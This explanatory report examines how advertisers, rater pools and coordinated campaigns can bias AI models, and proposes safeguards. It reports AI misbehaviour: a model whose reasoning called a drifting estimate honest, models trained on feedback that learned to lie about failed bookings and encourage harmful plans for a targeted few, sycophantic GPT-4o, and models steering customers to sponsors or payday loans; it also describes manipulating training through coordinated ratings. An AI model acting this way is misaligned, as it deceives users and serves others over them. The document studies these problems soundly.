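In a fourth test, coding agents had to pick the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all four, but the researchers randomly labeled them as the work of different models, so a fair judge would pick each label 25 percent of the time. On a set of mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code picked answers attributed to an older Claude model 37 percent of the time and those attributed to OpenAI's GPT-4o 26 percent. OpenAI's Codex favored the GPT-4o label on general questions but not on proofs. This kind of bias could affect which models companies buy, because they use models to compare the options.

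Betley and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models. They developed most of the tests on Claude, so they were more likely to find Claude's biases than those of other models, and many of the effects were small. The neutral and slightly negative results for GPT and Gemini also count against a general rule that models favor their makers.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted this. Under its constitution, Claude may weigh the legal, financial or reputational harm that its own conduct could cause the company, but should otherwise give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it advises people. This is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, because no company acted to bring it about. The user is still worse informed, and an investigator would find no system prompt that caused it.

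The same study shows that models can slant their answers for reasons other than profit. Users asked for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that a good cause would receive a donation if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an answer on the charitable side about 90 percent of the time, compared with the half expected of an unbiased model. In one case, where the good cause would benefit from an estimate of 40 million or less, Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its figure step by step to 36 million, repeatedly describing the estimate as honest in its reasoning. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore an unreliable way to check whether it is impartial.

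### The growth of advertising in chatbots

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put advertising in ChatGPT, and on February 9 it began testing ads with adult users in the United States, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. Advertisers initially had to commit at least $200,000, and within six weeks annualized ad revenue had reached $100 million. By the end of August it was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 20,000 advertisers in late August. About two months later the number had grown fivefold, to more than 100,000, according to OpenAI's October *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, which also reports 89 countries and 1.2 billion weekly users.

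Advertising revenue of $1 billion a year comes to about $1 for each weekly user and about $50,000 for each of the 20,000 advertisers. The gap looks like the one between Olson's scattered public and his organized industry, but the advertisers are unlikely to campaign together to make ChatGPT friendlier to advertising in general. They are themselves a large group, and each wants customers sent to it rather than to its rivals.

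OpenAI has the more concentrated stake, since it collects the whole $1 billion. Most campaigns now use bidding based on clicks or on results such as sales, so OpenAI has a direct interest in ads that people act on. The Minerals Management Service was in a similar position, because it collected revenue from the companies it inspected. OpenAI can see its ad revenue in every quarter's accounts, but a gradual loss of impartiality might not be recorded anywhere. OpenAI says its measures of users' trust have stayed strong but gives no figures.

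OpenAI also says that ads are labeled, appear separately from ChatGPT's answers and do not influence them. Pouryousef and colleagues know of one audit of live chatbot ads, which found that ChatGPT does show them below the response and apart from its text. In the flight experiment, by contrast, the model itself recommended the sponsor. An audit of where ads appear can't rule out that advertising slowly influences how OpenAI trains later models, but no evidence of this has emerged.

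Other companies have made different choices, several of which Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) describe in *Monetizing Intelligence*. Microsoft has ad formats designed for its Copilot assistant. Google uses both the question and the generated answer to choose ads for the AI summaries in its search results. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalize the ads in its apps. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It earns money from subscriptions and business customers, so refusing ads removes advertisers from the groups that pay for the model but leaves operators.

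In the United States, Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven AI companies about their advertising safeguards and introduced a bill to ban chatbot ads aimed at minors.

### The case that advertising widens access

The best argument for advertising is that it funds access for people who can't or won't pay. Each answer costs money to produce, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) presents ads as support for free and low-cost access. Only people on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan see them. Under the original terms, users could avoid ads by paying for a higher plan or by accepting fewer free messages a day.

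Ji and colleagues examine this argument with an economic model of a company that has no competitors and can't see how much each customer values good answers. A cheap plan brings in new customers, but it also tempts existing ones to stop paying for the expensive plan. The company therefore compares what it would gain from serving a person who values quality at θ with what it would lose on everyone who values it more. The result is

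*v*(θ) = θ − (1 − *F*(θ))/*f*(θ)

where *F*(θ) is the share of people who value quality less than θ, and *f*(θ) measures how many people value it at about θ. If people's valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *v*(θ) is 2θ − 1, which is negative for anyone below one half. A company that relies on subscriptions would offer those people nothing useful, even though they would benefit and might pay something.

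Advertising adds revenue when the company improves the service for users. If that revenue were 0.2 for each unit of quality, ignoring how much people dislike ads, the company would serve everyone above 0.4 instead of 0.5, giving access to one more person in ten.

Other users lose, including some who never see an ad. In the model, ads make the middle plans worse than they would be under subscriptions alone. Suppose a premium subscriber could get $5 worth of benefit, after paying, by moving to the middle plan. To keep her, the company has to leave her at least $5 of benefit on the premium plan. If ads cut the middle plan's benefit to $3, the company can raise the premium price by $2 without improving the premium plan. Ji and colleagues also find that a moderate limit on advertising can serve consumers better than either a ban or no limit, because it keeps some of the revenue that pays for the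 service.

The model's starting point doesn't match ChatGPT's history, since OpenAI offered a free version for more than three years before it sold ads. Advertising may have kept that version from shrinking or helped improve it, but the model can't show how much. OpenAI did not say in its August announcement what share of the free version's cost the ads cover. Competition could also keep the price of premium plans lower than the model suggests.

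Being open about advertising also has drawbacks for the companies. In an experiment that Ji and colleagues cite, people trusted an AI less when it disclosed advertising for a product they had asked about, because it seemed less neutral. In a survey of 1,000 American users, 27 percent said that ads would make them less willing to let an assistant use personal information to tailor its answers. A company that labels its ads may therefore lose some trust to a rival whose assistant secretly favors sponsors, at least until users find out.

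## AI models trained on the ratings of unrepresentative groups

Advertisers and operators influence an AI model through money, but the people who rate its answers can influence it without paying, because developers use ratings in training. Votes on public ranking sites also help people decide which model to use. The people whose ratings train or rank a model form its feedback pool, and they are seldom representative of its users.

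The people whose ratings train a model can lead it to serve its users less well. They may hold different views from most users, or reward answers that please them over answers that are true. A group may also organize to steer the model by rating far more often than everyone else, always in the same direction. Only an organized campaign like this would be capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires a group to seek the change deliberately.

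### How ratings become behavior

Developers call this kind of training reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters pick which of two answers to the same question they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, which scores answers, to predict the raters' choices as well as possible. The developer then trains the AI model to give answers that score highly.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the chance that a rater prefers A is

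1/(1 + e^(−*d*))

Equal scores mean that a rater is equally likely to choose either response, and a lead of 1 means a 73 percent chance that the rater chooses the higher-scoring one. If raters chose A 76 percent of the time, the reward model gives A a lead of ln(0.76/0.24), or 1.15.

Training then widens the gap. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes an idealized case in which training multiplies the model's original chance of giving an answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developer pushes toward high scores, and then rescales the chances to add up to 1. Suppose about three quarters of the raters preferred answer A to answer B, and the model was equally likely to give either before training. After training, it will give A 76 percent of the time if β is 1 and 97 percent of the time if β is 3.

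The formula counts ratings rather than people, so someone who compares 100 pairs of answers has 100 times the influence of someone who compares one. In practice, some raters do contribute far more than others. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences from 3,603 paid raters in five countries. The median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249.

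*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed what five companies had published about six families of models and found that developers increasingly use feedback generated by AI models, which often follow written principles. This shifts influence from human raters to whoever writes the principles.

### When a small group does most of the rating

Suppose a million people each see answers A and B once. Of these, 95 percent are ordinary users, who prefer A by four to one but rate only 1 percent of the time. The other 5 percent belong to an organized group that rates 30 percent of the time and always chooses B.

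| | Ordinary users | Organized group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People who prefer A | 760,000 | 0 | 760,000 (76%) |
| Ratings | 9,500 | 15,000 | 24,500 |
| Ratings for A | 7,600 | 0 | 7,600 (31%) |
| Ratings for B | 1,900 | 15,000 | 16,900 (69%) |

Although 76 percent of people prefer A, B gets 69 percent of the ratings. The reward model therefore scores B about 0.8 higher than A, and if β is 3, the trained model will give B 92 percent of the time. At the same rating rates, the group would need to make up only about 2 percent of users for B to get more than half of the ratings.

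Ordinary users have little reason to rate more often because a single rating hardly changes the model, which is an example of Olson's free-rider problem.

The developer can correct the result by weighting each rating by the inverse of the rater's participation rate. An ordinary user's rating then counts 100 times (1/0.01), and a group member's counts 3.33 times (1/0.3). A's weighted total is 760,000, and B's is 190,000 from ordinary users plus 50,000 from the group, so A again has 76 percent of the total.

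The correction works here because the ordinary users who rate have the same preferences as those who don't. In practice, people may rate mainly when they are delighted or annoyed. Statisticians call this participation bias, and *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings* (2025) describes established corrections for cases where people's likelihood of taking part depends only on characteristics researchers have measured. Weighting also fails if the developer can't tell the group's accounts from everyone else's.

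### Who the raters are

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, an early study of the question, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Models trained only on internet text expressed opinions closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The opinions of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to those of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. These people were similar to the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65.

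OpenAI's feedback-trained text-davinci-003 matched both very liberal and very conservative Americans less well than the company's older base model, davinci. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.71 for very liberal Americans and from 0.77 to 0.66 for very conservative Americans. This was partly because the newer model nearly always gave the same answer to a given question, whereas members of any real group disagree.

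Santurkar and colleagues caution that they had not identified the raters, because OpenAI had not published who rated answers for its commercial models. AI21's feedback-trained model showed no similar shift. A narrow pool of raters could explain OpenAI's results, but so could the company's instructions to them.

A later study, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), tested seven public reward models directly and found a different bias. The models best matched Americans from the South with less formal education. They ranked groups in a similar order, especially by income and political party, but agreed much less about education, so that part of the finding is weaker. The two studies give no reason to think that human feedback always favors the same people.

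Outsiders usually can't check whether a pool of raters resembles a model's users. Chalkidis found that companies disclose little about how they choose and train raters. One of the fuller descriptions is of Anthropic's raters in 2022. They lived in the United States, 68 percent were White, and most had degrees. Anthropic picked them from its most prolific workers, which gave a few people even more weight. Public datasets rarely record raters' demographics, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026).

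Raters' backgrounds may not matter much for some judgments. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters picked the better course of action in a series of scenarios. All the recorded demographic groups chose actions showing a given trait at about the same rate, although groups with similar averages can still disagree about particular scenarios.

Which raters are kept can affect the results even when nobody means to favor a group. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the raters who gave the most inconsistent answers from existing data, and the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped on 18.6 percent of prompts.

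Whether an unrepresentative pool of raters does harm also depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who supply evidence, as witnesses do, from raters who have authority, as members of a small legislature do. If raters only supply evidence, a narrow pool is a problem only when it leads the developer to worse conclusions, but if they have authority, leaving people out is unfair even when the conclusions are good. On contested political questions, it is hard to say what the public interest required without first settling which role the raters have.

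### Ratings that reward pleasing answers

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces GPT-4o's sycophancy, or tendency to tell people what they want to hear, partly to user ratings. An update to the model had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually points to a real fault, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, including some to the model's memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said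 that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The same kind of user approval that had helped train the model also helped clear it for release, so OpenAI's release checks could not catch an error in the training. The company tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

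This account doesn't suggest that any group was trying to steer GPT-4o. The ratings came from ChatGPT's users, and an update based partly on their approval served them badly. OpenAI is also our only source for the role of thumbs-up data, and it described several causes without measuring them separately.

Shapira and colleagues studied how this can happen even without thumbs-up buttons. They took quiz questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the model more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher and more truthful on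 the others.

A slight preference for agreement in most comparisons is not enough to make a model less truthful, because the strength of the raters' preferences also matters. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing reply to each of four corrections by 55 percent to 45, but prefer a fifth correction to the agreeing reply by 90 to 10. In log-odds, the agreeing reply scores 0.2 higher than each of the first four corrections and 2.2 lower than the fifth. On average it scores 0.28 lower than the corrections, so mild training will make the model more truthful.

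Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy gets worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the reply that shares it. They did not test this. If they are right, training on thumbs-up data from users is more likely to make a model sycophantic than training on comparisons by independent raters, even if the users are representative.

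Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated an extreme version of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small models on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. One model learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded, because users gave worse ratings when told about errors they could not see for themselves. In conversations resembling therapy, another model learned to encourage users' harmful plans, such as drug use.

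The researchers then ran the therapy simulation with only 2 percent of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. The minority's own ratings led the model to harm them, so a rating system can harm a few people while its average results look good.

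The study's main limitation is that AI models played the users and supplied the ratings. Williams and colleagues did not measure how many real people would reward such answers. They argue the result matters as long as a few would.

### Unequal access to a public ranking

Companies also have a stake in how people vote on public rankings, because a high place can bring them publicity and customers. On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models from these votes using the Bradley–Terry formula.

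*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If chance varies each score with a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average.

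The companies that provide the most popular models also received far more Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google got 19.2 percent of the data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7 percent. In an experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, and the model's win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. This shows that the data helps a model do well on questions like the Arena's, but not that it improves the model in other ways.

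The researchers disclose that several of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and that they began the study after noticing that visitors were seeing one of those models less often than its rivals. The site's operators published a response, and the seriousness of the problems is still in dispute.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the case for capture is incomplete. Large companies benefited, and people who relied on the ranking to choose a model may have been misled. But testing several versions is an ordinary way to improve a product, and nobody has shown that companies pressed for the site's rules to distort the results. Singh and colleagues think some of the problems may have grown gradually, as the organizers made one concession after another to large providers. This resembles Huntington's account of how the Interstate Commerce Commission gradually came to favor the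 railroads.

### Groups that organize to steer a model

A company or political movement could also organize people to rate models. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used more than 100,000 public votes from the Arena to calculate how coordinated voting would change its ranking of 55 models. Adding about 10 percent more votes moved some models up as many as 20 places, and adding under 2 percent moved many up two or three. Models near the top were harder to move, partly because they had already taken part in more contests.

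In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a few hundred ratings submitted through the ordinary feedback process measurably changed how a model answered all users. The effect persisted after the researchers mixed in normal ratings.

A group's coordination can matter more than its size. *Sync or Sink* (Karan and Vincent, 2025) studies groups that change their own data to influence an algorithm. In one comparison, a larger group did worse than a group half its size because its members followed the plan less consistently. Olson's argument about small groups would predict this.

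Developers can't remove raters' incentive to misreport their preferences without risking a much worse model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a classic theorem about voting. When there are more than two options, a voting rule that never rewards lying must either follow one fixed voter or choose between the same two options every time. A training method that never rewards dishonest ratings has the same defect. With 100 raters, such a method achieves, in the worst case, at most a hundredth of the benefit that the best possible model would bring them. Under existing methods, a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the model almost worthless to the group. These worst cases may be rare, and the researchers propose a method that reduces the incentive to lie without removing it.

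These studies use theory, experiments and recalculated public votes to show that an organized group could steer a model or a ranking. None documents a real group doing this to a model in public use, so the evidence for capture through ratings is much weaker than the evidence that feedback pools are unrepresentative or reward flattery.

The lack of known rating campaigns is only weak reassurance. Companies rarely publish their ratings, so outsiders would have trouble finding a campaign. Even the developer might struggle to tell one from a group of enthusiasts who sincerely prefer certain answers. Heavy rating by a small group can also be useful, for example if doctors rate most of the medical answers.

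Raters' standards can also shift on their own, so a sudden change in ratings does not prove there was a campaign. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes on models that had not changed. In 14 pairs of models that people compared often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. The same voters became harsher over time, although the study could identify them only by network address, which several people may share. In 2024 the stronger model in each pair still won about as often as before. A change in which model wins would therefore be better evidence of a campaign than a fall in approval.

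## Designing AI systems that keep serving their users

Developers have one advantage over governments in preventing capture, because they build the agent. Congress could only hope that the Interstate Commerce Commission would resist the railroads, whereas a developer can write software that never shows a model who is paying. But the developer also collects the money, so several proposals would have outsiders help prevent capture. Researchers have tested some of these measures on AI models, while the case for others rests on experience with regulators and other human agents.

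| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Keeping ads apart from answers | In use at OpenAI, but outsiders can't check the whole system |
| Requests that users add to their questions | Experiments on twelve models |
| Paired tests with and without a sponsor | Experiments with invented sponsors |
| Auditors the developer doesn't choose | Analogy with pollution audits |
| Representative feedback | Experiments on small or experimental models |
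| Rating schemes that resist manipulation | Mathematical proofs |
| Legal duty of loyalty | Analogy with human agents |
| Organized user representation | Analogy with consumer advocates |
| Funding without advertisers | In use, but nobody has measured its effect on answers |

### Keeping advertisers away from the answers

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that ChatGPT would carry advertising, it published five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026): ads will serve the company's mission, ads will not influence answers, advertisers will not see conversations, users can turn off personalization, and users' trust comes before revenue.

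The company has built the second promise into its software, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). One system writes the reply, and another, with its own models and code, turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads. A language model reads the conversation and nominates candidate ads, filters remove those that break the rules, and an auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays. The ad appears below the reply, with a neutral introduction written by a different model.

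OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, calls this a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". OpenAI doesn't give the formula, but in the usual version each bid is multiplied by a relevance score. Suppose one advertiser bids $5 for a click and has a score of 0.4, while another bids $3 and has a score of 0.8. The second wins by 2.4 to 2.0 despite bidding less, and pays $2.50, the lowest bid that would have tied with the first.

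This design closes off the simplest way to buy an answer, which is to put the sponsor's name in the model's instructions, as in the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues. As OpenAI describes it, advertisers can't add text to those instructions. But the evidence is mostly OpenAI's account, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objects in *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) that users can't audit whether the company has adjusted an answer to favor a product.

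### What separation leaves out

The separation between ads and answers works while ChatGPT is answering a question, but it doesn't cover OpenAI's earlier decisions about how to train the model and which version to release. Users might like two versions equally, even though one answers a question about a dripping tap by explaining how to fix it and the other also compares repair kits. The second version would lead to more clicks on ads. If OpenAI released it for that reason, advertising would have changed the answers without any ad reaching the system that writes them.

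OpenAI's principles would forbid this, since they put trust before revenue and rule out optimizing for time spent in ChatGPT. But these principles depend on managers to follow them, because separate software can't enforce them. A developer could go further by hiding advertising revenue from the teams that train models and choose between versions. I know of no developer that has published such a rule.

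Advertising could also affect which users and uses an AI company focuses on most. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) rules out ads for accounts that appear to belong to people under 18, and near topics such as health, mental health and politics. These exclusions protect people when they are easy to exploit, but they also mean that a conversation about depression earns nothing from advertisers, while one about a new kitchen might earn a few dollars per click. A company short of money therefore has a reason to improve its advice on kitchens first. Nothing shows that OpenAI has done this, and its need to keep subscribers gives it a reason to improve both.

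New kinds of ads will make the boundary between advice and advertising harder to see. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, found the first ads harmless enough but noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add other formats and "new ways for businesses to interact with consumers". One example is the sponsored agents it began testing in September. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced visual ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. A sponsored agent may run on separate software, but someone who was getting advice in the same app a moment earlier may not notice that the adviser has changed.

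### Labels and requests for a neutral comparison

Labels tell users when someone has paid for what they are reading, but the labeled ads that users like best may be worth less to advertisers. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted the same ad at four different points in a chatbot's answer and asked people which version they preferred. When the ad carried a "sponsored" label, preferences shifted toward placing it at the end. People also tended to dislike the positions where the ad was easiest to notice. OpenAI's placement below the answer fits those preferences, but advertisers who want to be seen will press OpenAI to change it.

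Users can also defend themselves. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight experiment on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They then added one of four short requests to the customer's message:

| Request | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
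| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Drop the booking-site role and act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The request for a table reduced sponsored recommendations more than a change to the operator's system prompt did. Rewriting the prompt to put the customer first lowered the rate at which GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight from 45 to 26 percent. With the table, it never recommended that flight.

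The table may not account for most of the improvement, though. That request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. Telling the model to pick the cheapest, without a table, worked nearly as well on the open models. But a traveler choosing a hotel may not be able to state a rule that settles the choice. The customer's message in the experiment also included both flights, whereas someone who relies on the assistant to find flights can't tell whether its table is complete.

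The experiment's results for harmful products were even less reassuring. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday loans to a customer in financial distress in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues didn't test the four requests with payday loans. They argue that a customer in financial distress is unlikely to shop around, so developers have to train models to refuse.

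For ordinary purchases, they mostly hope to teach people to ask for comparisons, and they expect price-comparison services to limit what sponsors can charge. Both could help, but most people won't learn to ask for comparisons to save a few dollars, for the same reason they don't follow rate hearings, and comparison sites often earn commissions themselves.

### Tests by outsiders

Asking a model the same question with and without a sponsor is a simple test, but small effects take many trials to detect. If a model would otherwise recommend a product about half the time, roughly 100 trials in each condition will usually reveal a shift of 20 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point shift takes about 1,600 trials in each condition. A company could therefore pass a small audit while steering thousands of customers.

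Auditors also need to test with different kinds of customers. In the replication, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight in 10 to 15 percent of trials when the customer had $500, and in about 90 percent when the customer had $200,000. A test using only poor customers would have made the model look almost impartial.

Someone then has to classify the answers, usually with another AI model. Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same replies, and the share counted as recommending the sponsor ranged from 47 to 71 percent. In their first attempt, the judging model used up its word limit on reasoning before giving a verdict, which produced a misleading rate of 4.7 percent. Ai and colleagues found that even the most consistent of eight leading models reversed about a quarter of its judgments when the two versions of an answer swapped places. Auditors should therefore publish their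 code and the replies, and have people check a sample.

Testing a live service is harder, because outsiders can't remove a sponsor from it. ChatGPT's Free plan lets users opt out of ads, so an auditor could open matched accounts with and without ads and compare the answers. This would detect an ad system that affected replies, but not any influence on training, since both accounts presumably use the same model. To test for that influence, an auditor could track whether successive versions recommend a company more often after it starts advertising, compared with similar companies that don't advertise. Even then, the company might have started advertising because its product had improved, which could also explain the extra recommendations.

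Outside researchers have begun by studying the ads themselves. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined who sees them on the free and low-cost plans. This can reveal unequal treatment, but testing whether ChatGPT's answers are independent of the ads requires different data.

Some auditors now work inside a developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. This gives outsiders access they couldn't get from a public chatbot, though advertising is not among the announced subjects and OpenAI runs the program.

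An auditor who depends on the developer's goodwill has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence is the Gujarat experiment, in which pollution auditors reported far more honestly when they were made independent of the plants. An AI equivalent would have developers pay into a common fund and an independent body assign auditors. Nobody has tried this, and far fewer people can audit a leading AI model than can measure smoke from a factory. If those few auditors hoped to work for the developers, the revolving-door problem would return.

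### Feedback from a representative group

A developer worried about unrepresentative raters can select raters instead of relying on volunteers. In stratified sampling, it divides users into groups, by country or age for example, and draws people at random from each in proportion to its size. This also limits the influence of organized groups. In the earlier example, 5 percent of users belonged to a campaign and 76 percent of all users preferred answer A. If everyone in a random sample of 1,000 users responded, measured support for A would usually fall between 73 and 79 percent, however eager the campaigners were.

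But people can refuse to answer. If the developer invited 10,000 users, and all 500 campaigners responded but only a tenth of the others did, support for A would appear to be 52 percent. The developer would have to pay or persuade ordinary users to answer, so sampling costs more than a thumbs-up button.

Reweighting existing ratings is cheaper, but it wastes information. In the earlier example, the correction gave each ordinary user's rating 30 times the weight of a campaigner's. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this formula, the 24,500 ratings carry only as much information as about 10,500 equally weighted ones.

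*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* compared the two approaches on models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One version trained only on ratings from a panel chosen by lottery to match the population, as some governments choose citizens' assemblies, while another used all the ratings but weighted them. The panel's models ranked first when judged against principles that a representative group of Americans had written, the weighted models second, and models trained on the raw ratings last. Matching the population by age or income may still leave out what matters most for a given question, such as medical knowledge.

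A developer can also ask the public for rules instead of ratings. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried this in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative, proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a set of principles, then trained one model on those principles and another on principles that Anthropic's staff had written.

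The two sets of principles overlapped by about half, and the public's set emphasized impartiality more. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful, but the model based on the public's principles showed less social bias. In this case, using the public's principles didn't noticeably reduce quality, although the researchers didn't test how either model treated sponsors.

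Public deliberation can still leave the developer in control. Anthropic's researchers decided which statements to combine, and the company had no obligation to adopt the results. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to those it used for its Claude 3 models.

### Ratings that are harder to manipulate

Representative raters can still exaggerate. Suppose a developer estimates how strongly each of five people prefers answer A to answer B. Four score 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the fifth mildly prefers B, with a score of −1. The average is 0.62, which favors A. If the fifth person exaggerates their score to −20, the average drops to −3.18 and B wins. The median, or middle score, is 1.0 in both cases.

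Kleine Buening and colleagues built their remedy on this property of the median. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately and trains the model toward a cautious version of the median. They prove that, with sufficiently varied data, raters gain little by lying and the model approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and ratings grow. This softens their finding that a method completely immune to lying can produce a model far worse than the best one.

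Even when everyone is honest, the median ignores how strongly people feel. If three people prefer A to B by 0.1 and the other two would be seriously harmed by A, with scores of −5, the median is 0.1, so A would be chosen. The average is −1.94, so B would be chosen if the developer used averages instead. A developer that used medians everywhere would resist campaigns better but could neglect a vulnerable minority.

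The method also needs enough ratings from each person to estimate what that person wants, and most chatbot users rate few answers. It also counts someone who opens a thousand accounts as a thousand people. In 2024, Chanwoo Park and colleagues proposed another approach, using payments to make honest ratings worthwhile. That could work with hired raters but is hard to imagine for users clicking a thumbs-up button.

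### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers, trustees and many other agents owe a duty of loyalty to the people they act for. They may not profit secretly from the relationship or work for the other side without permission. Several legal scholars want to apply this duty to AI.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) compared the legal and computer science ideas of an agent and found that the computer science one has no equivalent of loyalty or of rules on conflicts of interest. They want developers to train models to observe both. They would use agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent, but they don't want courts to treat software as a human agent, because it doesn't respond to penalties as people do.

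In one of their examples, a user asks an AI agent to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora. If the agent chose a hotel that paid the agent's operator a commission, a human travel agent's duties would suggest that it should disclose the payment and get the user's consent before booking. This rule would still allow commissions.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, also starts from agency law and the economics of principals and agents, but he is less confident about supervision. He argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail with agents that act very fast, in large numbers and for reasons nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl think software can be easier to monitor than people. Both could be right, since a computer can log every hotel an agent books without showing why the agent chose it.

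There is little evidence that developers can train models to be loyal to their users. In the closest test so far, telling a model to act only for the customer helped with GPT-4o but backfired with GPT-5.1. A duty of loyalty that depended on such an instruction in the system prompt would be unreliable.

An older objection is that a system serving everyone can't be loyal to everyone. A buyer and a seller might use the same model to negotiate over the same car. A human agent could not secretly act for both, but two copies of a model in separate conversations need not share what they learn, so each could keep its user's secrets. This separation helps less if a thousand users ask for help getting the same apartment. Loyalty to each user doesn't settle how the developer should treat them all. It also doesn't settle how far a model should go for its user at a stranger's expense, which is why human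 agents have to obey the law as well as their clients.

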